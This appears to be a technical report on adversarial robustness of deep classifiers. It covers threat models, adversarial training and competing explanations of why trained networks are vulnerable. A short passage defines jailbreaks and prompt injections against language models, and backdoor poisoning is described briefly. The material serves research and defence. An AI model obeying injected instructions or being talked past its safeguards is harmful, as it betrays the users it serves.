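# The limits of adversarial robustness in deep learning, and how to rank the vulnerabilities that remain

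## What an adversarial vulnerability is

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph or an email, one label from a fixed list. A modern classifier is usually a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly until the network labels a large collection of examples correctly. Networks built this way do very well on ordinary test data but still fail on inputs that look unremarkable to a person.

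Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the best-known demonstration in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each one. With the pattern added, AlexNet labelled the pictures as ostriches. The changes were so slight that the paper shows them magnified tenfold. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that an attacker chooses to make a model err, though it still usually means a slightly changed version of an input that the model handles correctly.

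### The threat model

Every model makes some errors, so an error alone is not much of a security problem. It matters who could cause it and what resources they would need. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, may change and has the resources to do. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the work dates from 2013, but the online copy is later) set out most of the parts of a threat model still in use, with a detector of malicious PDF files as its test case.

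An attacker may accept any wrong label or need a particular one. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls the first goal error-generic and the second error-specific. Biggio and colleagues add that an input that only just crosses the line between "malicious" and "legitimate" is a poor attack, because the defender can undo it by moving the line slightly. A sensible attacker therefore looks for an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

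Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters and training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a very strong assumption in its taxonomy of attacks, but justifies it as a test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Keeping the parameters secret gives only limited protection. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects similar data, has the target system label it, and trains a substitute classifier on those labels. The attacker then attacks the substitute, hoping that the same input will work on the original.

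A threat model also specifies what the attacker can change, and by how much. Someone disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. A spammer can alter only so many words before the sales pitch is lost. The set of changes that a threat model allows is called the perturbation set. For images, researchers conventionally define it with a norm, a measure of the size of a change.

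Most work measures the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit is an l-infinity norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value by up to about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest such change has an l2 norm of about 1.74. An l2 limit of 1.74 would also allow a change that looks quite different, in which three values go from zero to full brightness and the rest stay the same.

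Neither norm measures what a person sees, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one argument for the l-infinity norm. If every entry of a change is smaller than the finest difference the camera or file format records, a classifier has no good reason to respond to the change.

### Robust risk and adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data, where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, θ for the parameters, *L* for the loss, *D* for the distribution of the data and *S* for the perturbation set. The robust risk of the model is

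$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The formula takes the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause for each input, then averages these losses over all inputs. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different change for each input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust risk is one minus robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

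Adversarial training is an attempt to choose the θ that minimizes this quantity. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so people approximate it with projected gradient descent, a loop that starts from a random point inside the perturbation set. Each iteration computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. It moves every value a small fixed step in that direction and, if the result has left the perturbation set, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten iterations with a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The training procedure then updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the originals, and repeats with new attacks on the updated network.

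To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues took individual test images and restarted the loop from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack. The loop finds a harmful change within the allowed range, but not necessarily the worst one, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst loss. A model that withstands the loop may still fail against a better search, as many models with published claims of robustness have.

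### Early history

Research on adversarial examples predates the four papers from 2013 to 2017 that established this vocabulary. NIST traces early evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and dates adversarial examples against simple spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed that an attacker can find such inputs by following gradients. Szegedy's method was slow because it searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step that computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step was fast enough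 to run during training, which made adversarial training practical.

Mądry and colleagues repeated the step many times and supplied the formula above. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach." That was a reasonable hope in 2017. Seven years later, Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model set a record with 73.71% accuracy against a standard set of attacks.

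### Noise, drift, poisoned data and ordinary bugs

Models also fail for reasons that involve no adversarial example, and the remedies differ.

Random noise is the closest thing to an adversarial perturbation, but early experiments show that their effects are very different. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small digit classifier with changes averaging 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and its error rate on the attacked images was 100%. Random noise with a spread of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on randomly perturbed images instead, it stayed between 86% and 90%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses the change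 to each pixel so that the effects add up to an error. Robustness to random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

A natural shift in the data is different from an adversarial vulnerability. For example, a classifier trained on scans from a hospital's old scanner may become less accurate when the hospital buys a new one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats this as a separate problem, in which a model learns from several training distributions so as to do well on an unseen one. The shift can be large, but nobody designs it to cause errors, and it does not get worse in response to a fix, whereas an attacker watches for the fix and works around it.

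Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Adversarial examples exploit a trained model without interfering with its training. A backdoor attack combines elements of both. As NIST describes it, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error, which requires control over both the training data and the input.

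An adversarial vulnerability can't be fixed the way a software bug can, and comparing the two is what most misleads people who come from ordinary computer security. A programmer who finds a missing length check adds it, and the hole is gone from every updated copy. With an adversarial example, there is no faulty line to correct, because the training code did what its author wrote it to do. The nearest thing to a patch is training on the attacks already found. Goodfellow and colleagues did this, and their model still misclassified 17.9% of digits altered by the same kind of attack it had trained on, with an average confidence of 81.4% in those wrong answers. The weakness also isn't confined to one copy of one network. Szegedy and colleagues tested two small digit classifiers of different sizes and found that examples made for one caused errors in the other 6.6% of the time in one direction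 and 20.3% in the other, while larger random noise caused none. Those rates are modest, but an accident of one training run should not carry over at all, so why these errors do is a question about how trained networks work in general.

### Two cases that strain the definition

A perturbation set is supposed to contain only changes that leave the correct label correct, but sometimes it includes changes that don't. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified under attack at the 8/255 limit. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Some of these had become unrecognizable, and 39% looked like an object of another class, so most of the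 human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

The study was small and used in-house labellers and tiny images, so the exact share could easily change, but the principle doesn't depend on it. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like something else to everyone, a classifier that no longer labels it "horse" has made no error, and the picture is not an adversarial example even though the usual benchmark counts it as one. With the 727 images removed, the same model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The definition has to refer to the correct label of the changed input, which requires human judgement, and the norm is only an easily computed substitute for that judgement.

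The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because there is no agreed measure of distance between texts. The number of changed words is a poor measure, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. There is often no original input to compare with, either. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already criticised this emphasis on closeness in work on images. They argued that papers on defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" tied to no specific security concern, and they doubted that small perturbations pose a different kind of security problem from any other input an attacker might produce. Their objection is hard to dismiss for language models, where the perturbation set becomes any text the attacker can get into the model's input.

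Jailbreaks and prompt injections are the two kinds of attack that matter most there. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. The attacker is the user. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is typically the victim, and the attacker may never have accessed the system.

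The core of the definition, that an attacker chooses an input and the model errs, also applies to language models, but the test for what counts as an error does not carry over. It is easy to tell whether a model has misread a digit, whereas judging a jailbreak means deciding whether a reply is actually harmful. When Robey compared six automatic judges on 100 prompts and responses, he had to use the majority vote of three expert annotators as the standard. A language model's robust accuracy therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack.

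### Vulnerability, finding and risk

This report distinguishes between vulnerability, finding and risk, which people use interchangeably. A vulnerability is a persistent weakness in a system, meaning that within some threat model an attacker can find inputs on which the system errs. A finding is one demonstrated instance of a vulnerability, in which a particular input produced a particular failure in a particular version of the system. Risk applies to a system in use. NIST treats risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens that system, together with how severe the outcome would be.

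The PDF detector's vulnerability is that an attacker can add content to a malicious file until the detector passes it. One doctored file that got through is a finding. Neither establishes the risk, which depends on whether the detector is the only barrier, how often anyone tries to evade it, and what the malware does once inside. A digit classifier in a classroom exercise may have a much worse vulnerability but carry almost no risk.

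Confusing a finding with the vulnerability behind it causes practical problems. The 1,902 valid failures in the CIFAR-10 study are all findings from a single test set, and another search would turn up more. A developer can fix every one by training on it and still leave the vulnerability in place. The number of findings also depends as much on how hard people searched as on how weak the system is.

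A team working on ordinary software can aim to fix every known vulnerability. For machine learning, NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, that impossibility results for common mitigations have begun to appear, and that most defences are used because they seem to work. A team securing a machine-learning model will therefore always have open vulnerabilities, and with limited time and money it has to decide which to reduce first, which to contain with safeguards outside the model, and which make a planned use too dangerous. Each decision requires ranking the vulnerabilities, at least implicitly.

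## Why trained networks are vulnerable

Researchers have proposed many general causes for the vulnerability of trained networks but agree on none, and new proposals still appear. For example, *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapts an inequality from quantum mechanics to the problem. This section covers four explanations in full because each has a definite mechanism and some experimental support. All four concern what training does to a network, unlike theorems that hold for every classifier, trained or not.

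### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear, whereas earlier explanations attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme irregularity. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and chooses a class according to whether the score is above or below zero.

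Suppose the input has 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker may move each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Each one contributes only about 0.0003, but together they shift the score by

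$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the contributions are just as large but mostly cancel. The typical shift is then

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The attacker does better than random noise by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. This is why random noise was weak in the early experiments. The factor grows with the number of pixels, even if the maximum change to each pixel stays the same.

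A classifier can be vulnerable without being deep or complex. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one with no hidden layers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read digits altered that much.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of digits altered by an attack, with an average confidence of 1.2%, whereas a linear model misclassified 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%. However,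 the template units generalized poorly, and every deeper version with enough curvature to resist the attack did badly even on its training data.

The linear account also partly explains why attacks transfer from one network to another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, a change in the same direction should fool all of them. On attacked digits that a deep network and a shallow linear model both got wrong, the linear model chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the template network. Combining twelve networks to average out their individual quirks did not help much. The group still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole group.

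Two findings count against strict linearity as the cause of adversarial examples. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so if strict linearity were the cause, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Also, Goodfellow's single step would be the best possible attack on a linear function, but repeating the step works better on trained networks.

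This rules out the strict version. But the arithmetic requires only that the score keeps moving roughly the same way as the small changes accumulate, which it can do even if its graph has many bends. A more serious gap is that the arithmetic takes the weights as given. An attacker can shift the score by at most the size of the change multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, so a classifier that relied on a few strong signals would be much less exposed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack. Something in training leads them to rely on many faint signals instead.

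### Predictive features that people do not use

One reason could be that the faint signals are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the feature is useful if it goes up and down with the label on average:

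$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

A small example shows how strongly training can favour the fragile kind. Suppose an image contains two signals that vary independently and normally within each class. The first, a visible shape, averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, a faint texture, averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the shape is right about 84% of the time, and one that uses only the texture about 98%. The most accurate combination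 weights each signal by its average divided by its variance, which gives the shape a weight of 2 and the texture a weight of 200. A typical image of the +1 class scores 5. An attacker who can shift each signal by 0.04 hardly affects the shape but reverses the texture, and the score falls to about −3.

Dropping the texture would reduce the classifier's accuracy, so relying on it is not a statistical mistake. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for pairs of normal distributions, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance set by how the data vary and the norm that limits the attacker.

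The paper's main experiment tests whether real photographs contain such features. The researchers first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image they picked a target class, then used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to find a change, with an l2 norm of at most 0.5, that made the network assign that class. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size moves each pixel value by about 2/255. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a frog went into the new training set as "frog", though a person would still see a dog. Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

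With randomly chosen targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. A second version shifted every class to the next one on the list, so that all the dogs were labeled "frog". This is a harder test, because a network that learned the visible shapes would call every dog a frog and fail on the real test images. The network trained on this version still reached 43.7%, so the faint patterns must have carried information about what real frogs look like.

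Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced nearly the same activity as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these altered images without attacks classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly and 48.2% under attack with an l2 limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attack. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, robust accuracy was below 1%. Changing only the training data can therefore make a network much more robust, though full adversarial training did much better, at 82.5%.

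*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six replies to this work from independent researchers. Every attempt to replicate the experiments succeeded, and the disagreement was over what the results meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the attack had added traces of ordinary, robust features to the images. He trained a linear classifier that could use only features he could prove robust. Trained on the randomly relabelled set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real test images, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%, and possibly more than his simple classifier could detect. Trained on the shifted set, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% from that set is better evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

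Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, shows that the explanation does not cover every adversarial example, because some are bugs. He constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about real images, and showed that adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and maintain only that non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable until training discourages their use.

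In his reply, Eric Wallace found that a network can also learn to classify real images from another network's mistakes, or from the labels another network gives to unrelated pictures. In these cases and in the original experiment, a second network learns from labels that match the first network's outputs. Some of the 43.7% may therefore reflect how well one network can copy another from strange examples, which makes the number harder to interpret as a measure of what is in the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later raised a related doubt about whether features extracted from supervised classifiers are useful to any other kind of model.

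It also remains unclear what the non-robust features are. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) proposes one candidate, a "contaminated" feature, which mixes a robust signal with a fragile one that predicts nothing. Such a feature still meets the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but reply that a network trained on the shifted labels could not have learned anything from contaminated features. That seems right, but it means their argument depends on the experiment rather than the definition.

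The theory fits what researchers know about how adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted dataset made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the dataset, as we would expect if networks pick up the same fragile features.

### Superposition

A network must also store the features it learns, and it may not have room for all of them. Researchers who study how networks work internally often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. An image that contains fur pushes the activity along the "fur" direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it has to hold 100 features, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

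Overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. For example, the direction for one feature might overlap with those of 50 others by 0.1 each, in a network where activity below 0.5 has no effect. An ordinary image that fully activates three of the others produces a false signal of 0.3, which is below the threshold. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 produces a false signal of 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the network responds as if the feature were present. Small effects add up here as they do in the linear classifier, but they do so among the network's internal features, and the process can repeat at every layer.

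*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on a toy network in which the overlap between features could be measured exactly. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100 from them. The number of features it stores depends on how often they occur. If every feature is present in every input, the network has to store features separately and drops most of them. If features are rare, it can store more of them by letting them overlap.

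Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on inputs in which each feature appeared between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each network with changes 10% as long as the average input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per hidden unit. The one clear exception was a dip where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs. When they repeated the test with an older attack designed for this kind of network, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

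They then tested the other direction by training networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and also reduced superposition. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. However, the robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

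The evidence from a realistic network is much weaker. For ResNet18, an image classifier, nobody knows the full list of features, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions chosen from a long list. It rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They also counted the autoencoder's active features. In the last stage of the network, the count rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a repeated-step attack, as it should if the attack works through many overlapping features. But a single-step attack raised it only to 128, and an autoencoder might well activate extra features for any activity unlike its training data.

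Even if superposition falls when robustness rises, superposition may not be what makes networks vulnerable. Adversarial training discourages fragile features, and a network that drops them has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall as a side effect. Ruling this out would require changing the superposition in a real network and checking whether its robustness changed. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for doing so exists.

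They think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples and could explain all the main facts about them, including the mislabelled frogs. But superposition probably isn't the only cause, because the classifier for 3s and 7s has no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, and the attack still raised its error rate to 99%.

### How widely a class spreads

The most recent of the four explanations considers the whole set of images that a network places in a class, rather than the neighbourhood of any one photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. The manifold for "cat" contains every possible image that the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat, whether or not it looks like a cat to a person.

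To sample from this set, they start with an image of pure random noise and change it step by step in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", until the network is confident. They repeat this from many different noise images. To describe how the results vary, they compute the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and combine the variances into a participation ratio:

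$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, 10 if ten directions share it equally, and 3,072 if all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image do.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 for every class. For real photographs of a class it was about 10, and a second method of estimating dimension gave about 20. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats vary in almost every direction in which an image can vary, and nearly all of them look like noise. Results were similar for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, whose ratio was about as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

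The proposed link to adversarial examples is geometric. If the set for "cat" reaches almost everywhere, then a picture of a dog must lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension *d* in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

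where *R* is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With *D* = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when *d* is 10 and only 2 when *d* is 3,060. In their simulation, the total falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, however, while the longest change that the usual 8/255 limit allows is 1.74. The simple case shows the right trend but does not account for perturbations as small as real ones.

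They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios and a greater distance from a random image to the set, although none was trained with this in mind. Even the most robust had ratios of about 250, far above those of real photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios for horse, dog and deer fell to between 80 and 140, and some samples from those classes were recognizable as animals.

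The correlation is striking, but it is doubtful that the spread of the set causes the vulnerability, partly because of how the samples are made. Every sample begins as a noise image, and noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a few steps make the network confident, each sample ends up close to where it began, and the samples together still vary in almost every direction. The ratio is then near 3,072 because small changes are enough, which is what the ratio was supposed to explain. The relation between the ratio and the distance is therefore partly built into the measurement.

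Calling the ratio a dimension is also mathematically odd, because the set always has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, whether the network is robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any image above the 0.9 threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The ratio measures how evenly the set spreads, and a set can spread in all directions without passing close to any particular photograph.

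The results suggest that a network can gain robustness while the set for a class remains widely spread. One of the networks had 43% robust accuracy near real photographs, compared with zero for the ordinary network. But its ratio for "frog" was 3,016, meaning that the set for that class still extended almost everywhere.

The perceptual manifold therefore looks more like a useful restatement of the problem than a cause of it. It shows that errors also occur far from real photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2014, when a digit classifier assigned 98% of pure noise images to some digit with a probability above one half. They trained another network to reject all such noise, but it remained vulnerable to noise altered by a single gradient step. To test whether a low participation ratio causes robustness, researchers could train a network to have a low ratio without showing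 it any attacks, then measure its accuracy under attack. If that accuracy rose, Salvatore and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support.

### Which explanations compete

The linear argument is compatible with the other explanations. It describes how small changes add up, and attacks on fragile textures or overlapping features also depend on this. The perceptual manifold explanation is compatible too, since either fragile features or superposition could make a class spread across the space of images.

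The explanations that conflict are fragile features and superposition. If fragile features in the data are the source of vulnerability, a network with enough room for every feature would still be vulnerable, because the fragile features would still predict the class. If superposition is the source, such a network would be robust, even when trained on the same data. An experimenter could test this by creating two sets of artificial images in which every predictive feature is known, one with only robust features and one that includes fragile features, and training a narrow network and a very wide one on each set. Vulnerability in the narrow network trained on only robust features would point to superposition, while vulnerability in the wide network trained on the set with fragile features would point to the data.

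Small-scale results suggest that each mechanism alone is enough to make a network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks became vulnerable as superposition increased, and the classifier for 3s and 7s was vulnerable without any superposition. Nobody knows how much each mechanism contributes in a full-size network trained on photographs. Making such a network wider would not settle the question, because a wider network may use the extra room to store more features, including fragile ones.

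## Whether vulnerability is unavoidable in high dimensions

All four explanations concern what training does to a network, but a group of theorems, most of them from 2018, suggests that better training would not solve the problem. For certain kinds of data, any classifier that makes even occasional errors has an error close to almost every input, regardless of its design or training. The theorems rely on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure, where "measure" means volume or probability.

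The argument has four steps:

1. The inputs of a class follow a distribution that concentrates.
2. The classifier errs on a set of these inputs with a probability above zero, such as 1%.
3. In a concentrated distribution, every set of that size lies close to most of the points.
4. Most inputs therefore lie close to an error.

Step 3 can be settled by proof, but people can still disagree about whether real data concentrate, what counts as an error, and whether "close" is close enough to matter.

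### The bound for a normal distribution

The arithmetic is simplest when each value in an input varies independently and normally, with standard deviation *s*. Write Φ(*t*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) is 0.01. Suppose the classifier errs on a set *A* with probability Φ(*a*), and let *A*ᵣ be the set of all points within a distance *r* of *A*. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use as their main tool, is

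$$P(A_r) \ge \Phi\!\left(a + \frac{r}{s}\right).$$

With a 1% error rate, *a* is −2.33, so at least half of all points lie within 2.33*s* of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65*s*.

The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality, but it determines how large a move of 2.33*s* is relative to the inputs. In *n* dimensions, a typical point lies about √*n* × *s* from the centre. In two dimensions that is about 1.4*s*, so a move of 2.33*s* is longer than the distance to the centre. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is about 55*s*, and the same move is about 4% of the distance.

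The hardest error set to reach has a flat side and contains all points more than 2.33*s* beyond the centre in one chosen direction. A typical point is 55*s* from the centre overall but only about *s* from it along any single direction, so even this set is close to nearly every point. Any other error set with the same probability is at least as easy to reach.

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. At one error in a million, half of all points still have an error within 4.75*s*, and at one in a billion, within 6*s*. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, could at best double the distance.

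Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove the link for any distribution and any measure of distance. Let *h*(α, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within a distance ε of a set with probability at least α. Then every classifier *f* satisfies

$$\text{share of inputs within } \varepsilon \text{ of an error} \;\ge\; h(\text{error rate of } f,\ \varepsilon).$$

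The concentration argument proves that the data distribution limits how far a classifier with a given error rate can keep its errors from typical inputs. It does not show that a classifier must make errors, since the bound is zero when the error rate is zero.

### Two concentric spheres

The best-known test of the argument uses artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

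They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving each point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its correct label could not change. Starting from points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions, they found no errors with this attack once the network had trained for long enough.

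On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√*n*, so the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√*n*. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 for one error in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and compared error rate with distance at several points during training. The measured distances were always close to the theoretical maximum, so no classifier with the same error rate could have a much larger average distance.

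One of the three designs shows how such an accurate network can still make errors. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet more than half of its coefficients fell outside that range. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the directions where the coefficients are wrong.

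However, the same design trained on 50 million points learned a perfect boundary, with no adversarial examples on the spheres. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) objects that a robust classifier for this task is easy to write down, because it only has to measure the point's distance from the centre. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Two random points on the same sphere are almost always about 1.41 times its radius apart, so the method can use a distance threshold that connects the points of the inner sphere to each other and leaves those of the outer sphere isolated.

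The objection is correct and consistent with the theorem, because these classifiers make no errors for inputs to be close to. The objection limits what we can conclude about real tasks from the experiment. Robust solutions can exist for data that concentrate strongly, and ordinary training can fail to find them even when its error rate is too small to measure with any test set.

### Other distributions

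The argument applies to any concentrated distribution, not only to spheres and normal distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this in two steps. Suppose that any set containing at least half of the probability lies within a distance *b* of all but 0.5% of the points, and that the classifier errs on 1% of them. First, at least half of the points must be within *b* of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than *b* from every error would make up more than half of the probability, so all but 0.5% of the points would be within *b* of one of these points. Since errors make up 1% of the points, some errors would be within *b* of points that are farther than *b* from every error, which is a contradiction. Second, because the points within *b* of an error make up at least half of the probability, at least 99.5% of all points are within *b* of such a point, and therefore within 2*b* of an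 error.

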